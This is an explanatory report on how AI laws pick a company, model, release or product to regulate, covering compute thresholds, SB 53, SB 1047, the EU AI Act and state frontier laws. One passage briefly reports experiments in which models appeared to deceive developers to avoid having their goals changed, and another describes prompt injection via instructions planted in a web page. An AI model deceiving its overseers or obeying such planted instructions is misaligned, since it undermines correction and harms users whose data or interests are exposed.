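# Regulating AI Companies, Models, Releases or Products: How the Choice Affects Compliance

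## What an AI law can attach to

Every law or government order that limits how organisations build, release or use artificial intelligence has to attach to a company, a particular model, the release of a model, or a product and its use. Lawyers sometimes call this the regulated unit. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have chosen differently, and they have usually combined several units in one statute. The choice matters for compliance because it determines what a firm would have to change to fall outside the law. Depending on the unit, a developer might train a slightly smaller model, move spending to a sister company, keep a model in-house, or stop selling to employers. Only some of these changes would make the public safer.

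### From training run to product

Most of the debate concerns general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, such as drafting text, writing code and analysing images. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of such a system into six stages, which may involve several organisations.

Developers and data workers first collect text, images and other material, clean it, and filter out some of what is harmful or duplicated. In pre-training, the developer runs this material through a neural network. Whenever the network makes a mistake, the training process adjusts its weights, the numerical settings that determine its output. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which some developers own and others rent. A model's training compute is the total number of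 arithmetic operations used to train it, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Several laws use that number to identify frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, the developer shapes this model by training it further on chosen examples, or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. A different firm can do some of this work, for instance by training an existing model on a large set of medical scans.

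A model is distinct from the product built around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content filters, web access and links to other applications. Developers also add scaffolding, the extra software that lets a model plan, use tools and act over many steps. A rule about models may therefore not cover what the surrounding software adds.

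The developer can then use the system internally, offer it to outsiders, or do both. Release takes two main forms. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, and the developer cannot recall them. With a closed model, customers use it through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the developer's computers. Other companies can build products on that access. For example, one firm might design a customer service chatbot that runs on another firm's model. Developers monitor the model in use and keep updating it, so the model that customers use in December may differ from the one they used in June.

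Outsiders know least about internal use, the stage at which a developer uses its own model inside the company. It can precede or replace a public release. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish it from development because the system is already doing useful work, though only for the organisation that made it. They point out that staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and that an internal system, unlike a public chatbot, may have permission to change experimental code or start new training runs. Regulators can learn about a released product from user complaints, independent tests and press coverage, but they have almost no such evidence about an internal system unless the company chooses to disclose information.

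The terms "developer" and "deployer" recur throughout AI law. A developer is an organisation that builds a model, and a deployer is one that uses an AI system in its own work or services. One firm can be both, and statutes use the terms inconsistently. EU law calls developers "providers", as the law firm Orrick notes in *EU AI Act Update* (2026). In California, to "deploy" a frontier model means to make it available to a third party, which most people would call releasing it.

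Suppose a developer trains a model, and its engineers use it for four months before the developer sells access through an API. A software firm uses the model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain buys the tool to decide whom to interview. The developer and the supermarket are easy to label, but the software firm is harder because it built a system without building the model inside it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only use, host or build applications on other firms' models are not frontier developers under New York's frontier AI law.

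### Four units, and the stage each one catches

Company-based regulation applies to a developer because of a feature of the company, such as its annual spending on AI research. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the fullest case for this approach, which it calls "entity-based" regulation. Because the company exists before, during and after any training run, these rules can cover everything it does, including training, the four months of internal use in the example, staff vetting and the protection of secret algorithms. They are less useful once the model is running inside someone else's product.

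A company can also be hard to define. Large technology businesses are usually groups of legally separate firms, and a law that considers only one of them may miss most of the group's money. Legislatures deal with this by using the term "affiliate". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), generally known as SB 53, defines a firm's affiliate as anyone who controls it, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, directly or through intermediaries.

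Model-based regulation applies because of a feature of a model, nearly always its training compute. It can apply before training is finished. SB 53 covers a developer that has only started a training run, provided it intends to use enough computing power to exceed the threshold. Model-based regulation would not cover the supermarket, or a developer whose models all stayed below the threshold, however it used them.

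Release-based regulation takes effect when a company is about to make a model available to outsiders. The requirement may be mild, such as publishing a document on the day of release, or it may amount to a veto. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote in August 2026 that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria." Release is a convenient point for a government to step in because it is visible and the developer wants to proceed. The weakness of this approach is that it doesn't cover what happens before release. Kwon and Casper found that a federal bill of September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, allowed enforcement only once a system went to outsiders, so a model kept inside the company would have faced no enforcement, whatever it could do.

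Product- and use-based regulation applies to AI systems sold or used for particular purposes, such as hiring or medical diagnosis. It covers companies at the end of the chain, which in the example would include the supermarket and probably the software firm too. The size of the underlying model makes no difference, so a simple scoring program may fall under the same rule as a frontier model.

The stage a law should target depends a good deal on the harm. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that rules become less precise the further they are from the final use. The model that writes phishing emails also writes ordinary marketing copy, and detailed knowledge of viruses helps vaccine researchers as well as people who want a weapon. Whoever is close to the use can tell these apart more easily, but has to monitor a great many uses. The argument seems right for discrimination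 in hiring, which depends almost entirely on context. It is less persuasive for the harms that worry Ball and Ramakrishnan most. A model that tends to deceive people probably acquired that tendency in training, and a supermarket using the model cannot detect it, let alone fix it. Much of the disagreement between supporters of use-based rules and supporters of rules for developers is about which of these harms deserves a new law.

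### Trigger and duty

An AI law contains two separate decisions, which Ball and Ramakrishnan carefully distinguish. The trigger is the test for whether the law applies, and the duty is what the law then requires. A legislature can base the trigger on one unit and the duty on another, so the four units are not rival kinds of statute.

The table gives an example of each of four combinations. Two examples come from rules in force, one from a scholarly proposal and one from a failed bill.

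| Trigger | Duty about the model | Duty on the whole company | Duty on the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a model | EU AI Act and its Code of Practice: above 10^25 operations in training, a detailed report on that model | California's SB 53: above 10^26 operations in training, protection for whistleblowers | |
| Feature of a company | | Ball and Ramakrishnan (proposal): above $1 billion a year in AI research spending, regular disclosure of risky capabilities | |
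| Use | | | Texas HB 1709 (not enacted): AI in decisions on jobs, banking or insurance, a risk management plan and an impact assessment |

In the EU example, both halves concern the model. A model above the threshold counts by default as posing "systemic risk", the Act's term for a danger of large-scale harm. Developers that have signed the Code of Practice, a companion document on how to comply, must then write a report on that model when they put it on the market.

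California's SB 53 uses a model to determine which companies it regulates. Once a developer has trained one model above the law's threshold, it may not silence or punish covered employees who report a catastrophic danger arising from its activities, even if those activities don't involve that model. It must also report critical safety incidents with its frontier models to the state within 15 days. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year counts as a large frontier developer and has further duties. It must publish a safety framework, which is its written procedure for assessing and reducing severe risks, and send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Every frontier developer, large or not, must also publish a transparency report before or when it makes a new frontier model available.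 SB 53 therefore attaches duties to companies, models and releases, three of the four units, so calling it "model-based" is accurate about the trigger but misleading about much of the rest.

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the $1 billion figure in the company row only as sample wording, and they do not endorse any particular set of duties. Regular disclosure is one of their examples. The combination in that row is common in other industries. The Federal Reserve, for instance, supervises US banks with $250 billion or more in assets more closely because of their size, whichever financial products they sell.

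HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, would have placed duties on developers, distributors and deployers, with an exception for small businesses. In the hypothetical case, the supermarket would have had to write an assessment of the applicant-ranking tool even though it did not help build the tool. The EU's rules for high-risk systems are also based on the field of use, such as employment or education. They will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

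The combinations in the empty cells are possible. For example, a law could select developers by their spending and require each to publish a specification of how its public models should behave, roughly as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest. That would combine a company trigger with a duty about models.

Separating the trigger from the duty also clarifies disagreements about regulation. Someone who thinks training compute is a poor sign of danger is objecting to a trigger, and can still want developers to test their models. Similarly, a supporter of company-wide duties can accept a model-based trigger for now. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe this combination as a sensible intermediate step, although they would prefer a trigger that depends only on the company.

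### How to compare the units

We can compare companies, models, releases and products as units of regulation by asking four questions about each: whom the law covers, what the regulator must know, how the government detects and punishes a breach, and what a firm gains by changing its behaviour.

An AI law is well targeted when the firms that have to comply are the ones that create the risk. Because risk rises gradually, any legal trigger will misclassify some firms near the cutoff. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommend choosing a trigger by starting from the law's purpose. A test of company size makes sense if the aim is to spare start-ups, while the results of tests for a dangerous ability are more relevant if the aim is to prevent its misuse.

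The measures that could determine whether a law applies become known at different times. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but it learns how a model performs on safety tests only once the model exists, and how many people rely on it only after release. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a law can hardly expect a firm to handle its training data in a certain way if the firm discovers after release that the law applied. They also ask whether people agree on how to calculate each measure, and whether anyone outside the company can check it. They cite an earlier New York rule on AI to show that when firms decide for themselves whether a law covers them, many may conclude that it does not.

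To assess enforcement, Curl and Rozenshtein propose asking whether anyone can observe compliance, whether an agency has the authority, expertise and budget to act, and whether the penalty is enough to deter violations. A regulator can easily establish whether a developer submitted a model for review, but may need an audit or a whistleblower to learn whether the developer's internal practice matches its public promises. Research on crime suggests that the likelihood of punishment deters more than its severity does, so a large fine may do little to deter breaches that are unlikely to be detected.

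The last criterion, what firms gain by changing their behaviour, is the easiest to overlook when drafting a law. Toner and Fist, writing after a series of expert workshops in 2023, compare compute thresholds with the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000. Many customers responded by splitting large transactions into smaller ones. Toner and Fist expect AI developers to find similarly creative ways of counting their compute if strict duties depend on the total. A trigger can also discourage conduct that a government wants. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a law applied only to models with proven dangerous abilities, developers would have a reason not to look for those abilities.

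## Coverage by model: training-compute thresholds and their limits

Laws that regulate particular models usually use training compute to determine which ones they cover. A basic estimate of that compute takes one line of arithmetic and shows which models a threshold covers.

### Estimating training compute

For the neural networks behind current language models, training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are mostly the model's weights. Tokens are pieces of text, often a word or part of a word, that the model processes during training. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter. About two of these (a multiplication and an addition) are used to make a prediction, and about four to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

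Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is over the EU threshold of 10^25 and under the American one of 10^26. Later training adds to the total, but an extra 20% brings it only to 4.3 × 10^25. A model with 30 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations, less than a fifth of the EU figure, so it is below both thresholds. In the EU it would still be subject to the lighter duties, mainly documentation, that apply to all general-purpose models.

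Developers can also estimate training compute from the hardware they use. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that speed, training the larger model would take 10,000 chips about 19 weeks. In practice it would take longer, because chips rarely run at full speed. The European Commission (2025) covers both methods in an annex to its guidelines on general-purpose models.

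Agreeing on which compute to count is harder. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that the research linking compute to performance is based on pre-training, that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples) usually adds only about 1%, and that downstream firms fine-tune so often that remeasuring would be impractical. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, an explanatory passage, also includes fine-tuning before release and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by another model). The argument for ignoring later stages has weakened since 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan report industry estimates that post-training takes 10 to 20% of total compute, and many observers expect that share to grow.

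Synthetic data can matter much more than that. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates all 10 trillion tokens used to train the 30-billion-parameter model. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 8 × 10^24 operations here. Adding this to the smaller model's own training gives 9.8 × 10^24, more than five times the original figure. That is just short of the EU threshold, and using a slightly larger generating model would put the total above it.

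Ball and Ramakrishnan list other questions that a statute would have to settle. Training runs often crash and restart from an earlier saved version, and it is unclear whether the repeated work should count twice. It is also unclear whether to count the compute used by an experimental technique that needs a lot of it and achieves nothing. A model that kept learning after release would have no final total. They accept that legislators could answer these questions, but expect states to answer them differently, so one state might cover a model that its neighbour does not.

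### From executive order to statute

The 10^26 threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Companies planning to train a model above that threshold had to notify the federal government, report how they protected the model's weights, and share the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. No model on the market had yet crossed it, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

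*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, makes clear that the 10^26 figure was only a placeholder. The order's main definition described dangerous abilities, such as making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical weapons, and the Commerce Department had to write technical criteria. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but several state laws still use the figure.

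California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of covered models to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million. Legislators kept the same compute figure throughout but changed the test that accompanied it.

| Measure | Compute test | Additional test |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, interim definition (2023) | Above 10^26, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None |
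| SB 1047, Senate version (May 2024) | Above 10^26 | *Or* enough compute to match the expected performance of a 10^26 model from 2024 |
| SB 1047, final version (2024) | Above 10^26 | *And* a training cost above $100 million |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 (2024) | Above 10^25 creates a presumption | *Or* a Commission decision that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact |

Replacing "or" with "and" reversed how SB 1047 would have responded to technical progress. Under the Senate version, a developer that found a more efficient way to train an equally capable model would still have been covered. The final version would have exempted more models as computing became cheaper. For example, if a run of 10^26 operations cost $150 million in 2024 and prices later halved, the same run would cost $75 million and the resulting model would no longer be covered. From 2027 a state agency could have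 changed the compute threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million cost threshold.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models might give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. The cost test did not address this objection, because cost and compute both measure size. The Senate version would have addressed it only in part, because it compared general performance and might have missed a small model that was dangerous in one specialised area. The expert group that Newsom then commissioned (Bommasani and colleagues) called thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and advised legislators to provide for replacing the metric itself as well as updating the number.

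### Notification, rebuttal and designation in the EU

The EU's figure is ten times lower than the American one and has a different legal role. Under *Article 51*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a general-purpose model falls in the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to have them.

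*Article 52*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that its model will meet it. The two-week period can therefore start before training ends. *Recital 112*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that developers plan their training runs carefully and allocate the compute in advance. In the worked example, the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model would know from its plan that its training compute would reach 3.6 × 10^25.

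With the notification, the developer may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The developer bears the burden of proof, and if the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the class. Maldonado describes this rebuttal as showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but a developer that notifies before training has finished can offer little more than a forecast of its capabilities.

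The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of registered users. A model counts as having a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. A popular 30-billion-parameter model could therefore be designated despite its modest training compute.

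A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons. If the Commission refuses, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. Article 52 allows this only for designated models, so a developer whose model was classified under the compute presumption must make its case at the start. The Commission must publish a list of all models in the class, and it may designate any model that a developer failed to report.

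The EU threshold is formally one of several ways a model can enter the class, but Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, doubts that the others will matter as much in practice. The EU's AI Office lacks the resources to evaluate every general-purpose model, so it will probably rely on the compute threshold, the only test that gives a clear answer. The result matters to developers because the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover since August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

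### When a modified model counts as new

A law that regulates models must also define when a modified model counts as a new one. Under SB 1047, fine-tuning a covered model would have created another covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July, treat a modified model differently depending on who modifies it. If the original developer trains its model further, the result is still the same model, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). Another firm becomes the provider of a new model if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission presumes such a change when the modification uses more than one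 third of the original training compute.

For the 400-billion-parameter model, one third of the original training compute is 1.2 × 10^25 operations. A separate firm that carried out the additional 20% of training would use 7.2 × 10^24 and stay below the limit. But the firm may not know how much compute the original developer used. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that if a firm cannot reasonably know or estimate the figure for a model with systemic risk, the limit becomes one third of the 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The firm's 7.2 × 10^24 operations would exceed that limit. This is a realistic problem because developers of closed models often keep their compute totals secret.

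The European Commission expects few firms to reach either limit. Its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances and that most fine-tuning will not count. When a modifier does become a provider, the Commission limits its documentation duties to the modification. The one-third figure is an indicative criterion in guidelines rather than the Act, so the Commission could revise it without new legislation. The amendments to the Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 dealt with other subjects, chiefly the rules for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

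One third is a high threshold if the aim is to catch modifications that make a model more dangerous. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Since fine-tuning has typically used about 1% of pre-training compute, a firm could change a model substantially while staying far below the threshold. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge, in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), notes that the Commission still assesses case by case whether a change is significant. It could therefore act against a dangerous modification that uses little compute, but firms face some uncertainty as a result.

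### The case for a compute trigger

Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for using compute. They start from scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction errors fall in a regular way as developers increase its training compute. Better prediction tends to bring better performance on practical tasks. More capable models can do more harm when people misuse them, and their failures matter more because more people rely on them.

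Compute is also convenient for regulators. Developers can estimate it in advance, and the companies that rent out chips can confirm roughly how much a customer bought without seeing the customer's code or data. Small errors seldom matter, because the largest training runs have grown about fourfold each year. A developer that estimates 3.6 × 10^25 operations can be wrong by half and still be on the same side of both thresholds.

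A high threshold spares small firms because that much compute is expensive. The 400-billion-parameter model would take about 32 million chip-hours even at full speed. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is $64 million before staff costs, so few start-ups would reach the threshold by accident.

Evading a compute threshold should also do less harm than evading bank reporting rules, because a developer that cuts its training compute will usually end up with a weaker model. This does not hold if the developer only uses creative accounting to report less compute, as Toner and Fist expect some to do, because the model is then just as capable.

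Outsiders have trouble verifying which models exceed a compute threshold because many developers do not disclose their training compute. The research group Epoch AI has therefore identified models that likely exceed 10^25 FLOP by looking for benchmark scores as good as those of models known to exceed it. This method uses capabilities to estimate compute, whereas the law uses compute as a proxy for capabilities. A regulator with access to cloud companies' records could verify training compute more easily.

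Heim and Koessler recommend compute as a first filter that identifies models for closer examination. Evaluations, rather than compute, should then guide which safety measures a developer must take. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) assigns compute the same role. Many criticisms of compute have less force against this use, because a filter that catches some harmless models imposes a relatively small burden if it triggers only a notification and a set of tests.

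### What the count leaves out

Missing a dangerous model is a more serious failure of the filter, and developments since 2024 have made it more likely. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Such models perform better on many tasks when they reason for longer. If the 400-billion-parameter model uses 100,000 tokens to reason about a question, it performs about 8 × 10^16 operations, none of which count as training. A customer who pays for ten times as much reasoning may therefore get much better results without changing the model's legal status.

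The small versions of these models are harder to cover with a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models of the time at coding and mathematics. Within months, o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in those subjects. Coding ability matters for public safety because it helps people carry out cyberattacks.

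Distillation has a similar effect. A small model trained on a large model's outputs acquires much of the large model's ability at a fraction of the cost. Maldonado adds that developers can also shrink an existing model by storing its weights less precisely or removing some of them. New York's legislature included distilled models in its frontier AI law, but dropped that provision, along with a $100 million cost floor, in March 2026 to match California's wording. Counting synthetic data, as the EU does, partly addresses this, but the worked example shows that even 10 trillion machine-written tokens may not be enough to put a small model above the threshold.

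Developers can also run many small models together, for example by dividing a research task among a hundred copies of the 30-billion-parameter model. Running more copies adds nothing to the training compute, so the model's total under the law would still be 1.8 × 10^24 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that such a system is less dangerous than one large model. They add that if a covered model doing AI research discovers a much more efficient design, the developer could use it to build a more capable successor that falls below the threshold.

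Caputo drew a wider conclusion in January 2025, when several developers were reportedly disappointed with their latest large pre-training runs. He argued that regulators could keep track of the frontier because only a few companies could buy the necessary chips and energy. If progress came from other methods, more firms could take part and governments would find them harder to identify. Pre-training has continued to improve since then, but the argument still holds as long as firms can also reach dangerous capabilities more cheaply.

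Heim and Koessler's main reply is that efficiency improves gradually, which gives regulators time to adjust. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that the most powerful models of the following few years would probably exceed any threshold then under discussion. The thresholds would therefore mostly miss models somewhat behind the frontier. How much that matters depends on whether the earlier frontier models they match were already dangerous. If a large model could help an amateur build a weapon, failing to cover a small model that matches it a year later is a serious omission, particularly if anyone can download the small model.

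### A growing number of covered models

A fixed threshold also catches more models every year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP. It projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030 if trends in investment, chip prices and the number of models continue. The projections vary widely, from about 10 models by 2027 and 61 by 2030 in a conservative scenario to 80 and 528 in an aggressive one.

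These totals include only publicly known models that meet Epoch AI's standard for being notable. They also count all versions built from one pre-training run as a single model, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count once. That resembles the EU's treatment of further training by the original developer, but a law that counted each version separately would cover many more models.

Most of the additional models would not be at the frontier. In Epoch AI's median scenario, only about 11 of the models released in 2030 would use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. By then, a law written for a handful of exceptional systems would apply mainly to ordinary ones. Maldonado calls the result a compliance tax on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more that the regulator's few technical experts would have to divide their attention among all the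 covered models. Neither burden rises in proportion to the number of models, since one company may train many of them and reuse the same safety procedures.

The problem is more immediate in the EU because its threshold is lower. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months. Experts and EU governments had asked the Commission to update the figure, but it had not committed to doing so. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware.

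There are reasons to move the threshold in either direction. It might be lowered because more efficient training produces a more capable model from the same amount of compute. It might be raised because cheaper computing brings smaller firms above the threshold, and because experience may show that models of a certain size are harmless. Heim and Koessler add that the right level depends on how well society can withstand attacks and failures. No single adjustment can satisfy all of these considerations, because the threshold is meant to reflect both a model's danger and its developer's ability to bear a regulatory burden.

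American regulators have had trouble with such updates before. In the 1990s the government restricted exports of supercomputers according to how many operations they could theoretically perform per second. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* recounts how ordinary commercial computers kept exceeding the limit and how the metric eventually became obsolete, leaving the controls ineffective for several years. Changing a federal regulation normally takes several months to several years. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, courts have been less willing to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so Congress would need to give an agency explicit authority to revise the threshold. Authority to change a compute figure might not allow the agency to switch to another measure.

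The same paper suggests that a law could instead target unfamiliar models. Similarly, under US chemical law, the Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of known substances, and anything not on the list is new and needs approval. An AI regulator could exempt a type of model from the rules once it understood the risks. This would stop the list of covered models from growing indefinitely, although someone would still have to decide when a model is familiar enough.

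### Triggering on dangerous capabilities

The most direct alternative is to cover any model that can do something dangerous, such as find and exploit unknown software flaws without help. The law would then cover the 30-billion-parameter model if it had that ability, whether its developer trained it from scratch or distilled it. Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, develop such a definition in consultation with companies and update it regularly.

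Maldonado wants the category of covered models to stay small and follow the frontier, and the EU's definition also compares each model with the most advanced ones. A relative definition keeps the regulator's workload manageable, but a model's ability to help with biological weapons doesn't become safer because newer models are better at it. A fixed description of the dangerous ability therefore fits the purpose of preventing catastrophes more closely.

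A capability trigger comes too late to govern most of training, and it depends on difficult measurements. Developers and regulators can compare compute totals fairly objectively, but they may disagree about whether a test shows a serious risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of experiments in which models appeared to deceive their developers to avoid having their goals changed. Researchers dispute whether this predicts behaviour outside the laboratory. If whether the law applied depended on such a finding, the developer could contest it for months.

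Their warning that developers would avoid looking for dangerous capabilities bears most directly on compliance. Suppose a law imposes $20 million a year in safety duties on any developer whose own tests reveal a dangerous capability. Thorough testing would then risk a large bill that a company could avoid by not looking. The public would lose information, because it relies heavily on developers to discover and disclose what their models can do.

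This argument is convincing against a trigger based on the developer's own findings, but legislators can write the test in other ways. The Senate version of SB 1047 based the test on the performance someone "could reasonably" expect from a model, so a developer could not have avoided coverage by remaining ignorant. Under EU law, the Commission can designate a model whether or not the developer has tested it. Both approaches need evidence from someone other than the developer, which is hard to obtain before release.

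Combining the two triggers deals with the problem more fully. Heim and Koessler recommend requiring developers to test any model that crosses a compute threshold, then using the results to determine which safeguards it needs. Skipping the tests would itself be a violation. A developer could still gain by testing badly, such as by giving the model poor tools or too little time to reason. Independent evaluators or minimum testing standards would reduce that incentive.

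Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung consider setting limits on risk itself. Under US aviation rules, for example, a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Koessler and colleagues conclude that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the only basis for decisions, and that relying on them could tempt companies to produce artificially low figures. For now, they would use risk limits mainly to help decide which capabilities call for stronger safeguards.

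Even a well-designed combination applies further tests only to models that pass the first filter. If a developer distilled a dangerous ability into a model trained with 1.8 × 10^24 operations, the compute rule would not require the developer to test it, and the regulator would probably learn of the ability from someone else.

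## Coverage by company: spending, revenue and corporate groups

A law that covers developers based on their spending or revenue instead of training compute avoids many of the problems with compute thresholds. Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed this approach in July 2025, and three American states have since enacted frontier AI laws that include a test of company size. All three laws combine that test with a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, as do a bipartisan House bill and a blueprint from ARI. Coverage therefore depends on how the two tests are combined as well as on the dollar figures.

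### The argument for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan start from how quickly models change. OpenAI released o1 in the same month that Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and a threshold that assumed ever larger training runs immediately fitted the technology less well. OpenAI itself had changed far less, so a law that covered the company because of its research budget would not have needed amending. Most legislators are also generalists and can follow changes in corporate spending more easily than changes in training methods.

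The paper compares US drug regulation, which applies to individual products, with financial regulation, much of which applies to the company. A failure in a bank's internal processes may make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug that has left the factory can't normally become more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does later. Ball and Ramakrishnan put AI closer to banking, because developers must keep defending their models against new attacks. A model that resists every known attack may be vulnerable to a new one months later. In a prompt injection attack, for example, someone plants instructions in a web page so that an AI agent reading it reveals private information or acts against its user.

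The comparison suits closed models best. An open-weight model is more like the drug, because its developer cannot recall it once the weights are published. The decision to publish them therefore matters much more than later supervision of the company.

Some serious risks also have little to do with the properties of any one model. A developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent such failures. Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a company with two models, one that can work independently but knows nothing dangerous about biology, and a much weaker one that was trained on unpublished data about biological threats. A regulator that examined either model alone might find little to worry about, even though the two together could be dangerous.

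These examples support company-wide duties more strongly than a company trigger. SB 53's whistleblower rule is triggered by a model but already applies beyond that model. A company trigger adds coverage only when a developer with risky practices has no model above the compute threshold.

Frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to build, and Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms build them. A high spending threshold would exempt start-ups and let a regulator with few technical experts concentrate on the largest developers. It would also reduce the advantage large firms gain when every firm has to pay the same fixed compliance costs.

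Their remaining reason is that a spending test lets the government start collecting evidence while researchers still disagree about which capabilities are dangerous and how to measure them. One purpose of regulation is to help settle those disagreements.

### The sample trigger

The paper's sample wording would apply the law to any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on covered research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. It defines covered research and development as work on advanced models, trained on large and varied datasets, with the "express or foreseeable aim" of performing many kinds of intellectual task at a human level or better.

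The definition of research excludes many large companies. A carmaker could spend $2 billion on self-driving software without coming under the law, because it isn't trying to build a general-purpose model. The drawback is that coverage depends partly on a project's aim, which a developer could dispute in borderline cases.

Because the test counts planned spending, it covers new companies early. Suppose a start-up raises $3 billion in January and budgets half of it for research that year. The law would apply at once, before the start-up had trained anything. If the test used only the previous year's accounts, the start-up would have a year to build and use a powerful model before the law applied.

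Ball and Ramakrishnan offer several variations. A legislature could change the figure, count only spending on computing power, or accept either of two kinds of spending. It could also combine a company test with a model test, as American legislators have done.

### The tests in laws and bills

California acted first with SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). A company that trains a model above the threshold of 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, and one whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year is a large frontier developer. According to the legislature's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law should follow the frontier "while avoiding burdening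 smaller companies behind the frontier."

New York now uses the same two tests. Its governor signed the original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the earlier definitions with California's almost word for word. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

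Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law also has the 10^26 and $500 million tests, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It too takes effect on 1 January 2027, but many of its duties start only in 2028 (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

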